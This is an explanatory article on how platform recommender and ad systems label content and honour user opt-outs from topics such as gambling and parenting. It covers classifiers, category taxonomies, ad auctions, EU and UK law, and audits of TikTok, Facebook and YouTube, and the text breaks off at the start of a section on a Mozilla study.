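# Honoring User Opt-Outs When Harmful Content Escapes Its Category

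## How recommender and ad systems label content and apply opt-outs

Social networks, video sites and music services use software to choose most of what their users see. A recommender system chooses posts and videos for each person, and an ad system chooses the advertisements that run between them. Many platforms let people tell these systems what to leave out. This is called an opt-out, or declared exclusion, and people usually make one by flipping a switch next to a word such as "gambling" or "weight loss".

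Users choose their opt-outs from a short list of topics. Google's *Customize your ads experience* names five sensitive topics that a signed-in user can limit: alcohol, dating, gambling, pregnancy and parenting, and weight loss. Spotify's *Managing your ad preferences* lists the same five plus social issues and politics. Each switch relies on a category taxonomy, the platform's fixed list of categories, and every item the switch should affect needs a label, the category a person or program has assigned to it. An item that is new, borderline, reworded or mislabelled may lack the right label and can then reach someone who asked not to see it. Where it gets through depends on how items reach the screen.

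### From upload to screen

X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The accompanying documentation from X (2026) describes each stage, so we can use it to follow a single item. Suppose a man uploads a video of his winning betting slip.

X's software stores the post, and classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) check it for spam and rule violations and identify what kind of post it is. A neural network also turns the post into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar items get similar lists.

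When another user opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the system finds the rest by searching across X by similarity. It turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It then multiplies each number by the matching number in a post's embedding, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. With two-number lists, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a betting video at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while a gardening video at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18. Real lists are longer, and the small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers. The search retrieves the betting video because it is close to things the user has liked, and it needs no category names to do so.

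Ten filters then narrow down the candidates. Most do routine cleanup, such as removing duplicates, old posts, and posts the user has already seen. Two apply the user's own choices by removing posts that contain muted keywords and posts from blocked or muted accounts. The published list has no filter for a whole topic.

Next comes ranking. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post, among them liking it, replying, lingering on it, pressing "not interested" and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

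Final score = Σ (weight × P(action))

The weights are positive for likes and shares and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. The highest-scoring posts appear after a final check for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a similar process for Facebook's suggested posts, with predictions that include how long a person will look at a post and whether they will take a screenshot.

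This kind of ranking relies on a person's past behavior. If someone has watched betting videos for two years, their history predicts that they will watch more, and it doesn't record a private decision to stop. An opt-out lets them tell the system about that decision.

### The auction for ads

An advertiser first describes the audience it wants to reach. On Facebook, it can do this by demographics, interests and behaviour using "detailed targeting", as Popular Science's *Facebook is making a big change in how it serves ads* explains. Each time a person opens the app, the platform holds an instant auction among the ads whose audience includes that person to decide which ones to show.

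Meta's ad auction combines the advertiser's bid, the likelihood that the user will engage with the ad, and the ad's quality, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Google ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*.

Suppose a sportsbook bids $50 for each new customer and a shoe company bids $20 for each sale, ignoring ad quality. If the platform estimates that a former bettor has a 1 in 100 chance of signing up with the sportsbook and a 1 in 200 chance of buying the shoes, the sportsbook ad is worth 50 cents and the shoe ad 10 cents, so the sportsbook wins. For someone who has never bet, the chance of signing up might be 1 in 1,000. The sportsbook ad is then worth 5 cents and loses to the shoe ad, still worth 10 cents. Gambling ads may well win most often for the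 people with the most reason to opt out of them.

Spotify tells users that changing their preferences won't affect how many ads they get, and that ads from other categories may replace the ones removed.

### Where labels come from

A label can come from the advertiser or creator, from a human reviewer, or from a classifier.

The cheapest way to label ads is to have advertisers declare what they are selling. IAB Tech Lab, the standards body for digital advertising, maintains an Ad Product Taxonomy, which it describes as a standardized way to make these declarations (IAB Tech Lab, 2022). A 2022 update added a way to declare foods high in fat, salt or sugar. But the accuracy of the labels depends on the advertisers' care and honesty.

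Human reviewers work from written criteria. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, an audit of Facebook's ad controls, Castleman and Korolova (2024) scored ads by hand for how closely they related to a topic: 0 for unrelated, 0.5 for somewhat related and 1 for directly related. For the topic of parenting, a childcare service scored 1 and a toy scored 0.5. A yes-or-no label couldn't show that the toy was only somewhat related. Hand-scoring is practical for an audit like this one, which collected 3,868 ads, but not for every ad on a large platform.

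Classifiers therefore do most of the labeling. AdMob, the Google service that places ads in mobile apps, sorts ads automatically and does not rely on the advertiser's own categorization. Google's *List of sensitive categories* says the company cannot guarantee to block every related ad.

Such a classifier typically gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1, for how strongly it resembles the category. The platform sets a threshold, and items that score above it get the label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ads are for gambling. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier labels 40 ads, of which 36 are for gambling and 4 are for something else, such as a children's card game. Recall is the share of gambling ads that it found, which is 36 of 50, or 72%. Precision is the share of its gambling labels that are correct, which is 36 of 40, or 90%. The 14 gambling ads it did not find are missed labels, and a filter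 that relies on this classifier will let them through.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might increase the number of labelled ads to 64, of which 46 are correctly labelled. Recall would rise to 92%, and precision would fall to 72%. The classifier would miss only 4 gambling ads, but the platform would hide 18 harmless ads from everyone who opted out, which is over-blocking. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a platform needs a better classifier to reduce both.

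### What the lists look like

Even a perfect classifier can only sort items into the categories that exist. The industry's two main category lists both come from IAB Tech Lab. The Content Taxonomy describes what a page or video is about, and the Ad Product Taxonomy describes the product in an ad. IAB Canada's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Product Taxonomy 2.0* illustrates the difference with roughly this example: "alcohol" can refer to a recipe that uses wine or to an ad for wine. Many companies still describe ads with the content labels, according to IAB Tech Lab's chief executive, Anthony Katsur, and MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab Updates Taxonomy For Mapping Content To Ads* (2025) reports that this lets ads run where they should be restricted.

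The lists are hierarchical, and some categories are in odd places. *Content Taxonomy v3.0* puts "Casinos & Gambling" under "Attractions", along with zoos and theme parks. The copy of version 2.0 in Displayforce's *Taxonomy* puts "Lotteries and Scratchcards" under "Shopping", next to coupons and grocery shopping. A company that used that version to block casinos would miss lotteries unless it also looked under "Shopping".

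Google draws its own lines. For the app publishers who use AdMob, "Gambling & Betting (18+)" is a restricted category, off unless the publisher allows it. "Social Casino Games", where players can win nothing of value, is a separate category that publishers have to block themselves. The switch for ordinary users merges the two: Google labels it "Gambling (including social casino games)". Fantasy sports, sweepstakes and financial spread betting appear in Google's *Allow gambling and betting ads* as gambling-related types that the company's display network already allows, outside the restricted category, except where the law forbids them. (Location-based gambling is on both sides of that line: the page includes it in the restricted category and also among the types already allowed.)

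Definitions also differ between list-makers. Google AdMob's "Weight loss" category leaves out general fitness ads, but Castleman and Korolova, who studied Facebook's "Body Weight Control" topic, counted fitness products and services as directly related to it and listed the gym chain Planet Fitness as a relevant advertiser.

Meta and Google have both expanded their ad opt-outs in stages. Facebook's *What are my ad preferences and how can I adjust them* listed alcohol, parenting, pets, and social issues, elections or politics as topics users could ask to see fewer ads about. According to Popular Science, Meta planned in November 2021 to add gambling and weight loss the following year. 9to5Google's *Google now lets you limit gambling, dating, pregnancy, and other sensitive ads* (2022) traces Google's opt-outs from alcohol and gambling on YouTube in December 2020 to the current five topics.

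### Where an opt-out can act

After a person opts out, the platform can apply the request to the advertiser's targeting, the pool of eligible items, or the ranking.

When a Facebook user chooses "See less" for a topic, advertisers can no longer target that user by specifying an interest in that topic. But advertisers only partly decide who sees an ad. If a sportsbook targets adults in the United States without specifying any interests, a user who chose "See less" for gambling is still in the audience, and the platform's own model still estimates how likely they are to sign up.

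Castleman and Korolova argue that this gap has widened. Meta now promotes Advantage+ audiences, a tool that finds likely customers from past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar users, so advertisers do not need to name interests. The researchers hypothesise that "See less" then has no clear way to affect which ads are delivered. They could not inspect Meta's code to confirm this, but it fits Facebook's description of the control. The help text also promises fewer ads on the topic, but apart from hiding ads one at a time, the only mechanism it names is the bar on interest targeting.

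A filter removes items that carry the excluded label from the pool before the person can see them. Ad exchanges, the marketplaces where websites sell their ad space, do this for publishers. A sports site that wants no gambling ads sends a list of blocked category codes with its request for bids. Opti Digital's *Blocking advertisers and categories* shows this list as a field named "bcat" followed by codes such as "IAB1" and "IAB7". The filter compares only codes, so a gambling ad labeled with a code that isn't on the list gets through. Google's limits on sensitive topics appear to work similarly for individual users. Google explains that a person who has limited alcohol ads may still see an airline ad showing someone with a glass of champagne, because it isn't an alcohol ad.

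Lowering an item's rank is the mildest option. On Facebook, "Show less" temporarily reduces the ranking score of a post and of others like it. The post can still appear if the alternatives score lower. Suppose a formula like X's gives a like a weight of 1 and a mute a weight of −10 (both invented). A betting video with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a mute scores 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. A gardening video with an 8% chance of a like and no chance of a mute scores 0.08. The betting video still ranks first, even though the penalty halved its score.

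A filter that works as designed therefore fails mainly when an item is missing the label for the excluded category. With the other two methods, the platform can also ignore a label and show an item marked with that category.

### Four ads for one person

Consider a person who has stopped gambling and selects "see fewer gambling ads". (Britain's gambling regulator publishes instructions for doing this on YouTube, in Gambling Commission's *How to control the gambling-related ads you see on YouTube*.) Four ads are waiting:

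- a sportsbook, which takes bets on matches;
- an app that sells contracts on match results, which pay out if the chosen team wins;
- a pair of running shoes;
- a service that helps people recover from gambling addiction.

Only the sportsbook ad carries the gambling label, so a category filter removes it and lets the other three through. This is right for the shoes and probably for the recovery service, which the person may be glad to see. But the contracts app, whatever its legal status, lets people stake money on who wins a match, which is very close to what this person gave up. If they meant to exclude it, the filter has a precision of 100% (its one removal was correct) and a recall of 50% (it removed one of two unwanted ads).

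An opt-out that acts on targeting could do worse. If the sportsbook did not target people by their interest in gambling, even the one correctly labelled ad stays in the auction. Lowering the rank of gambling ads would push the sportsbook down, but it could still win when few other advertisers were bidding for this person.

A lower classifier threshold might catch the contracts app, but a classifier that relies on wording could well remove the recovery service first, because an ad for the recovery service will probably contain the word "gambling" and an ad for the contracts app may not.

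## What a user asks for by opting out, and what platforms and laws promise

The person who gave up gambling told the platform only the subject they wanted to avoid. A full declared exclusion has four parts:

- the subject, or what the user doesn't want to see;
- the strength, which is usually "fewer" or "none";
- the duration, which might be one football season or the rest of the user's life;
- the reason, such as addiction, grief or plain boredom.

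Platforms mostly ask users only which subject to avoid and decide the rest themselves. They set the strength of the opt-out by how they word the switch. Facebook used to let users choose the duration. In 2018 they could hide an ad topic for six months, a year or permanently, according to Cool Mom Tech (2018), which suggested the shorter periods for an election season. Google's switch for a sensitive topic is either on or off, with no place to enter a reason. Yet the reason often determines how much a mistake matters. A betting ad that gets through wastes a few seconds for someone who is bored with such ads, but it may do much more harm to someone recovering from a gambling addiction.

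### Controls that resemble an opt-out

Several other controls also change what people see, and it is easy to confuse them with a declared exclusion.

A dislike is a reaction to a single item. Spotify users can tap "dislike" on an ad, but Spotify can't tell from the tap whether they object to the product, the voice or hearing the ad for the tenth time.

Blocking removes a source of content. Meta's *Can you block or hide ads showing on your Facebook account* explains that Facebook users can hide all ads from one advertiser. Someone who hides one sportsbook's ads can still get ads from its competitors.

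A privacy opt-out limits the data a company uses to choose ads. If a Google user turns off personalised ads, Google stops using their activity to choose ads for them, but a casino can still advertise to them. A privacy opt-out can also conflict with an opt-out from a type of ad. In its instructions for YouTube, the Gambling Commission tells readers to leave ad personalisation on because they need it to control which types of ads they see. Under the menus it describes, a person could not opt out of both tracking and gambling ads.

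With a parental control, someone other than the viewer makes the choice. Google's Family Link, for example, lets a parent manage a child's account.

A platform-wide rule applies regardless of what the viewer wants. Meta prohibits showing ads for alcohol, financial products and weight loss products to anyone under 18, according to *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023). Teenagers can also choose "See Less" for topics the rule allows, such as a genre of TV show, and that choice is a declared exclusion.

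### What Google and Meta promise

Google lets users ask for "fewer" ads on ordinary topics but warns that this doesn't block anything. Someone who asks for fewer jewelry ads and then searches for "earrings" may still get ads for earrings.

Google aims to show no ads about its five sensitive topics to users who opt out, but it commits only to trying. It says it will make its "best attempt to not show you ads about those topics". The Gambling Commission quotes the message YouTube users saw after opting out, "We'll try not to show ads from this category," and adds that Google won't guarantee the result.

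The limits work only while the user is signed in, and a search can bring the topic back. Someone who has limited dating ads but searches for the best dating app may see ads for dating apps. Google's *Default ads treatment* says the company may separately restrict ads for alcohol and gambling, among other things, for anyone who isn't signed in or who appears to be under 18.

Meta promises less in its help text for "See less", which Castleman and Korolova reproduce. Meta tells users there that "you won't get as many ads about that topic" and that they may still see some. If a user would have got 40 parenting ads this month without opting out and Meta shows 39, it has kept its promise. The user can't check even this, because they don't know how many they would have seen otherwise. The confirmation message says the change will happen "soon", which Castleman and Korolova call vague and took to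 mean within a couple of weeks.

There is a good reason for cautious wording. A company that promised "none" would break its word at the first missed label. But Meta is willing to use stronger language elsewhere. It "prohibits" weight loss ads for a 17-year-old and offers "fewer" to an adult with an eating disorder who asks for the same thing. (A prohibition can leak too, so this doesn't prove that Meta could deliver "none" to either of them.)

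A company could honestly make a firmer promise by treating the two ways an opt-out fails separately. It could guarantee never to show users who opt out an ad it has labelled as gambling, since that is within its control. It could also publish an estimate of how many gambling ads it fails to label, which would give users some idea of how much unwanted content still reaches them.

### An opt-out after a stillbirth

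Gillian Brockell, a video editor at *The Washington Post*, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. She had posted with hashtags such as #babybump and clicked on a few ads for maternity wear. When she came home from the hospital, her feeds were still full of baby products.

After her son was stillborn, a woman tried to stop the pregnancy ads she was seeing. In an open letter, reprinted in full in The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018), she described clicking "I don't want to see this ad" and giving the reason "It's not relevant to me". She then saw ads for nursing bras and strollers. In BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, she said she had been trying to indicate that she was no longer pregnant, but the system seemed to have classified her as having given birth.

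That was her inference, and ads for new mothers might have arrived anyway because her due date was in January. But her explanation points to a real ambiguity. A woman who has just had a healthy baby would also find maternity wear irrelevant, so she might click the same button and give the same reason, yet be glad to see an ad for a stroller.

Rob Goldman, Facebook's vice president of advertising, apologised and told Brockell about a setting that could hide ads on painful topics, which covered alcohol, parenting and pets. In an addendum that the NZ Herald reprinted, Brockell replied that she had known the setting existed but had been unable to find it a few days earlier. The option was under Settings > Ad Preferences > Hide ad topics > Parenting.

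After she turned it on, she saw an ad about adoption. She wrote that she hadn't been searching for adoption and was "miles away from anything but grieving". A father who had opted out because his children were grown might have scrolled past the same ad without noticing it. Both would have chosen "parenting" from the menu, and the platform could not have told them apart.

Brockell also got an email from Experian, a credit-monitoring company, inviting her to finish registering her son. No Facebook setting could have stopped that.

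She proposed that companies not wait for an opt-out. They had started the baby ads based on inferences from what she shared, so they should stop them the same way, for instance when a post contains the word "stillbirth". Goldman said Facebook would consider it. This would spare grieving parents a search through the menus, but the company would have to guess that someone was bereaved, and it might pause baby ads for a pregnant woman who was writing about a friend's loss. An explicit opt-out avoids the guess, provided that the person can find the setting.

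### Why a declaration should outrank watch time

Brockell's hashtags and clicks all predicted an interest in baby products, and all of them were out of date. Her case suggests a general argument for putting what people declare ahead of what they do:

1. Platforms treat behaviour as evidence of what people want.
2. For some content it is poor evidence. People look at things they are trying to give up, and at things that upset them.
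3. An opt-out is evidence about exactly these cases. Users often know why they looked at something, while the platform knows only that they did.
4. Further watching after the opt-out adds little, because people who enjoy the content and people who are struggling to quit both watch it.
5. Hiding something by mistake usually costs less than showing it by mistake. A user can turn an opt-out off again, but can't unsee an ad.

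If these premises hold, an opt-out should outrank watch time on its subject until the user withdraws it.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the second premise as inconsistent preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user who has both impulsive and reflective preferences. The platform in their model aims only to make the user happy, but it can observe only engagement, such as how long the user stays. Even this platform can go wrong, because some content changes that raise engagement make the user happier and others make the user worse off. A user can therefore spend long sessions on the platform and get very little out of them. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

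Invented numbers make the third and fourth premises easier to judge. Suppose 1,000 people watch a lot of betting videos, of whom 900 enjoy them and 100 are trying to stop. If 1% of the first group and 50% of the second opt out, the opt-outs come from 9 people who enjoy the videos and 50 who are trying to stop. Before a viewer opts out, the platform should put the chance that they are trying to stop at 10%. Afterwards, it should put that chance at 50 out of 59, or about 85%.

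Now one of these 59 people watches betting videos again on Tuesday night. If both groups are equally likely to do that, the chance that this person is trying to stop stays at 85%. If people who are trying to stop are only half as likely to watch on any given night, the odds fall from 50:9 to 25:9, or about 74%. Two more such nights would bring the chance down to about 41%, treating each night as independent. So the fourth premise depends on how differently the two groups behave, and a platform that knew they behaved very differently would have some reason to pay attention to watch time. It would still have to weigh the harm of being wrong, because even at 41%, showing more betting videos means taking a large risk with someone who asked for help.

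A fair objection to permanent opt-outs is that people change their minds. Someone who hid parenting ads after a loss may have a child three years later and want to see them again. The platform can ask users whether they still want the opt-out, or it could let them set an end date, as Facebook did in 2018. A message about parenting ads is itself a reminder, so the platform should ask rarely. If it gets no answer, it should leave the opt-out in place, because letting it lapse by default would be worst for the people who need it most.

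Another objection is that people's choices show what they want better than their words do, an idea called revealed preference. Plenty of people say they want documentaries and then watch something else, which is a good reason to distrust surveys. The objection is less persuasive against an opt-out, because opting out is also a choice, and the user had to find a menu and give something up to make it. A click shows a preference only among the items on the screen, so it can't show that the person would have preferred none of them.

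Searches are a harder case. When someone who has limited dating ads types "best dating app", they are making a new and specific request, and Google can reasonably argue for showing dating ads in response. That argument is weaker for gambling, where the search may be the relapse the person wanted to prevent. The Gambling Commission warns that watching a gambling-related video can also lead to gambling ads on YouTube. Watching a video is much weaker evidence than a search that someone has changed their mind, though Google may only be matching the ad to the video.

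The argument is also weaker when the user opted out only because they were bored. Someone tired of jewelry ads probably isn't fighting an urge to look at jewelry, so a later search for earrings is decent evidence that their interest has returned. Google's weaker "fewer" setting suits that situation well enough.

### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Three of its articles relate to opt-outs, but none gives users a right to exclude a topic.

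Article 26 requires platforms to tell viewers, for each ad, who placed it, who paid for it, the main parameters used to select them and, where applicable, how to change those parameters. It also bans ads that rely on profiling (automated analysis of personal data to predict things about someone) with sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation. If a court treated an inferred pregnancy as health data, the ban could cover some of the ads that Brockell saw. But the ban restricts the data used to target an ad, not what the ad is about, so a stroller company could still reach her without using sensitive data.

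Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Where a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the screen where the ranking appears, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. For feeds, at least, that should prevent a setting from being as hard to find as Brockell's was. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* calls the Act the first supranational regulation to address users' control over recommender systems. But Article 27 covers only the options a platform already offers, so a platform without a topic opt-out doesn't have to create one.

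Article 38 goes further, but only by requiring very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. This could help a former bettor, because the feed would no longer use years of watching betting videos to predict what to show next. But a feed of the newest or most popular posts would still include betting videos whenever they were new or popular.

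These duties cover disclosure, access to settings and the use of data, but none of them applies to a category of content the user has chosen to avoid or requires that the user see less of it.

### What UK law requires

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* does attach a duty to categories of content. Section 15 requires the largest services to offer adults features that give them more control over certain content, as far as is proportionate. Once a user turns one on, the service must use systems "designed to effectively" reduce the likelihood of encountering the content, or alert the user to it. The features must be easy to access, and the service must give every registered adult the earliest possible opportunity to keep or change the default setting. Users would then not have to search through menus for the setting, as Brockell did without success.

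Section 16 lists the content. It covers:

- material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders;
- abuse that targets race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment;
- material that incites hatred against people on those grounds.

The duty applies only to user-generated content. The list doesn't include gambling, alcohol, parenting or ordinary dieting, although a post with extreme fasting instructions could count as eating disorder content.

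So neither the EU's Act nor the UK's requires a platform to offer an opt-out from gambling ads in 2026. Under these two laws, the switches that Google and Meta offer are voluntary, and a user who finds that one doesn't work can't rely on either law to demand a better one. (The registers that let people bar themselves from gambling sites are a separate matter.)

The UK duty doesn't yet apply, even to the listed content. Section 16 came into force in January 2024, but Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, didn't publish its register of the services covered until 10 July 2026, after a legal challenge by the foundation behind Wikipedia. The register includes Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The duties to offer these controls start once the final code of practice is in force. Ofcom's consultation on the draft closed on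 2 October 2026, and it has committed to publishing the final version by mid-2027.

The duty covers content that the Act defines largely by what it does, so a post that promotes self-harm is included whatever label the platform has given it. The Act requires only systems designed to make users less likely to see such posts, and it doesn't specify how much less likely. Under Ofcom's *User Empowerment Assessment Guidance* (2026), also still a draft, services would rate how likely adults are to encounter each kind of content as negligible, low, medium or high. These ratings would cover adults in general, so they wouldn't measure what reaches a person who has opted out. Ofcom could fine a service that breached its obligations up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

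The draft code also relies on labels. Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026) proposes that services first determine which content falls into the listed categories, then let users choose not to encounter it or to get a warning. Ofcom acknowledges that some content will escape these systems, and it also proposes letting users report it, block or mute accounts, and turn off comments on their own posts. Blocking and muting don't depend on a label, but users generally have to know that an individual account posts such content before they can block it, and they often know because they have already seen some.

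Under the draft, services whose terms of service prohibit all of the listed content wouldn't have to offer the filter or the warnings. If a post promoting self-harm got past such a ban, a user who wanted to avoid it would have the blocking and muting tools but no filter for that topic.

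## How well existing opt-outs work

An unwanted item gets past an opt-out either because the platform never gave it the label the user excluded (a missed label) or because the platform showed it despite that label (an ignored label). A user who opted out of gambling content, for example, would see the same betting video in both cases.

The amount of unwanted content that still arrives after an opt-out, its residual exposure, depends on both:

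Residual exposure = unwanted items × (1 − share labelled × share of labelled items removed)

Suppose a person's feed would contain 1,000 items a week, and 40 of them are what the person meant by gambling. Platform A labels 70% of those 40 and removes 90% of what it labels. Platform B labels 95% and removes 66% of what it labels.

| Of 40 gambling items | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as gambling | 28 | 38 |
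| Removed | 25 | 25 |
| Shown because of a missed label | 12 | 2 |
| Shown despite the label | 3 | 13 |
| Residual exposure | 15 | 15 |

Platform A needs a better classifier. If it removed everything it labelled, 12 items would still get through, but if it labelled all 40, only 4 would. Platform B already labels nearly everything, so perfect labelling would only reduce the number of items that get through from 15 to about 14. Removing everything it labels would reduce that number to 2.

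To repair its opt-out, Platform A may have to lower its classifier's threshold, which would hide more harmless items. Platform B doesn't need any new labels to repair its opt-out, but it would lose the viewing time or ad revenue that those 13 items bring in.

Outside researchers can count what reaches a user, but they usually can't see the platform's labels. Most audits therefore measure only a total, like the 15 in the bottom row, with no way to break it down by label.

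### Rejecting a topic on TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts to test how well people can get rid of a topic on TikTok's main feed, the For You page. It compared skipping unwanted videos with pressing "Not interested". Both methods fall short of a full declared exclusion because they apply to one video at a time, so users have to keep repeating them and rely on TikTok to work out the topic.

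Two TikTok accounts rarely get the same feed, so it is hard to tell what effect an opt-out button had. The researchers solved this by cloning accounts. They recorded the data that one account's app sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, changed the data so that it seemed to come from a new account, and sent it again. TikTok then personalised the new account's feed as if that account had watched the same videos. In a trial with cooking videos, the researchers found no statistical difference between four clones and the original, and all five got far more cooking videos than fresh accounts did.

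The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic and three stages of 200 videos in each run.

In the first stage, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on the topic that TikTok recommended. TikTok quickly began recommending more videos on the topic. Of the 200 recommended videos, 89 were on the topic in the cooking and betting tests and 76 in the fitness test. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos and three on fitness or betting.

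In the second stage, clones of the interested account began rejecting the topic. Some skipped every video within two seconds, while others watched each video on the topic and then pressed "Not interested". In the third stage, half of these clones kept rejecting the topic and half went back to watching it.

The clearest effect sizes come from a smaller test on cooking alone, with two cloned accounts for each behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". Compared with watching, the button cut cooking's share of the feed by 84% and skipping cut it by about half. In the 15 full runs, the button beat skipping by a statistically significant margin in ten, and the two did about equally well in the other five.

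An 84% cut is large, and the test may understate the button's effect. The accounts that pressed it had watched each video first, which signaled interest to TikTok.

But the button only brought cooking videos back to roughly the level seen by accounts with no cooking history; the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. That fully works for someone who wants TikTok to forget an old interest, but someone who wants no cooking videos would still see them 4.75% of the time, or about ten in every 200 videos. Accounts with no cooking history also saw about three betting videos in every 200, so a former bettor whose feed returned to that level could still see three a day if they watched 200 short videos a day.

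### When the watching starts again

The third stage tests whether a rejection lasts. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when an account that went back to watching the topic got significantly more of it than an otherwise identical account that kept rejecting it.

| Runs with a relapse, out of 5 | After skipping | After "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness | 4 | 2 |
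| Sports betting | 2 | 1 |

The button gave more protection than skipping, but in a third of the runs renewed watching still brought the topic back. For cooking, that may be what the user wants. For betting, a stated wish to stop should count for more than one evening's lapse, but in one of five betting runs the topic came back when watching resumed.

Betting relapsed least often, though this may not mean that TikTok handles it more carefully. An account can only start watching betting videos again if some are still in its feed, and betting is rarer on TikTok than cooking or fitness. The researchers kept the stages to 200 videos partly because too much negative feedback could have left nothing to watch in the third stage. With five runs per topic, the difference between one relapse and two could also easily be due to chance.

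The study's measurements depend on another classifier, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, which classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags, TikTok's suggested words, and the uploader's name and profile. It agreed with the majority of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time. Its recall was 92% for betting but 79% for cooking, so the study probably undercounts cooking videos.

ChatGPT's mistakes could also make the "Not interested" button look more effective than it is. The accounts pressed it only on videos that ChatGPT recognised, so TikTok may have learned to remove those while still showing the ones ChatGPT missed, which the study didn't count. The human raters worked from the same text as ChatGPT and never watched the videos, so both could miss a betting video with an innocent caption.

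Unlike these accounts, real people like and share videos, follow creators, have several interests at once and forget to press buttons. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who find that "Not interested" does nothing for them. The button is easy to overlook, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find it. The study didn't test TikTok's keyword filters, which come closer to a declared exclusion because the user sets them in advance.

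The researchers couldn't see TikTok's labels, so they can't say whether TikTok failed to label a leftover cooking video or ignored its label. But when an account started watching cooking again, TikTok easily found more cooking videos to show it. At least in those runs, the topic seems to have returned because new watching outweighed the old rejections, which is closer to ignoring a label than to missing one.

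### Asking Facebook for fewer ads on a topic

Castleman and Korolova tested Facebook's "See less" control, a topic opt-out, with 201 people in early 2024. The test on parenting ads included 110 people with young children. The other 91 participants, who were interested in fitness and had dieted, joined the test on ads about body weight control.

Each person shared eight ads from their Facebook feed in the first round and seven in each of two later rounds, about a week apart. In the second round, the researchers randomly chose people to select "See less" for their topic, and 74 did. Everyone else left their settings alone. The researchers then averaged their relatedness scores (0 for unrelated, 1 for directly related) for each group:

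| Average relatedness of ads | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, chose "See less" | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.139 |
| Parenting, no change | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.191 |
| Body weight, chose "See less" | 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| Body weight, no change | 0.029 | 0.120 | 0.161 |

The study itself probably caused the steep rise in body weight ads. In the first round, 79 of the 91 people saw no ads on that topic, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers and Noom, which share data about visitors with Meta. They asked 62 people in the parenting test to do something similar. These visits gave Meta fresh evidence of interest in the topics that "See less" was meant to reduce. The test was demanding but fair, because people who are trying to avoid a topic don't always stop looking at it.

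Both comparisons suggest that "See less" may help. The parenting score fell by 0.024 among people who chose "See less" and rose by 0.061 among the others. The body weight score rose by 0.076 in the first group and by 0.132 in the second.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the control did nothing, was 0.229 for parenting and 0.129 for body weight. Correcting for multiple tests raised these to 0.305 and 0.258, above the study's threshold of 0.1.

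Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, but their data can't distinguish a useless control from a weak one. Each person supplied at most 22 ads. With seven ads in a round, a single stroller ad changes a person's score by 0.14, which is more than the difference between the parenting groups. In the last round, people who had chosen "See less" scored between a quarter and a third lower than the others on both topics. That could be a real effect or chance, and a study with several hundred ads per person would be much more likely to show which. The researchers suggest a longer study, like the Panoptykon Foundation's on Facebook, but with more people.

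The study shows that "See less" is not a filter. A working filter would have brought the scores close to zero within a week, but the parenting score was 0.139, equivalent to about one directly related ad in seven.

"See less" may also work worst for the people Facebook considers most likely to want the ads. Among those who chose it for parenting, women aged 25 to 45 went from 0.155 to 0.183, while everyone else went from 0.187 to 0.041. The corrected p-value was 0.085, below the study's threshold but above the more common 0.05. The researchers found no such difference for body weight between the groups they expected to be targeted and everyone else. The parenting result is a reason for a larger study, especially since women of that age are the most likely to choose this opt-out after losing a pregnancy.

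Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" notes might have helped to show whether Meta had failed to label an ad as parenting or had ignored the label. If a user had opted out of parenting and the note listed an interest in parenting as the advertiser's targeting criterion, that would strongly suggest an ignored label. But most notes on the 222 related ads from the last round listed only generic reasons, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. The study therefore can't prove that Meta recognised a Pampers ad as a parenting ad, though it's hard to believe that it couldn't.

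### Why two YouTube studies disagree

In 2022, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an audit of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, and the group determined what the button did. It sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing at all. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports how many unwanted recommendations each kind prevented:

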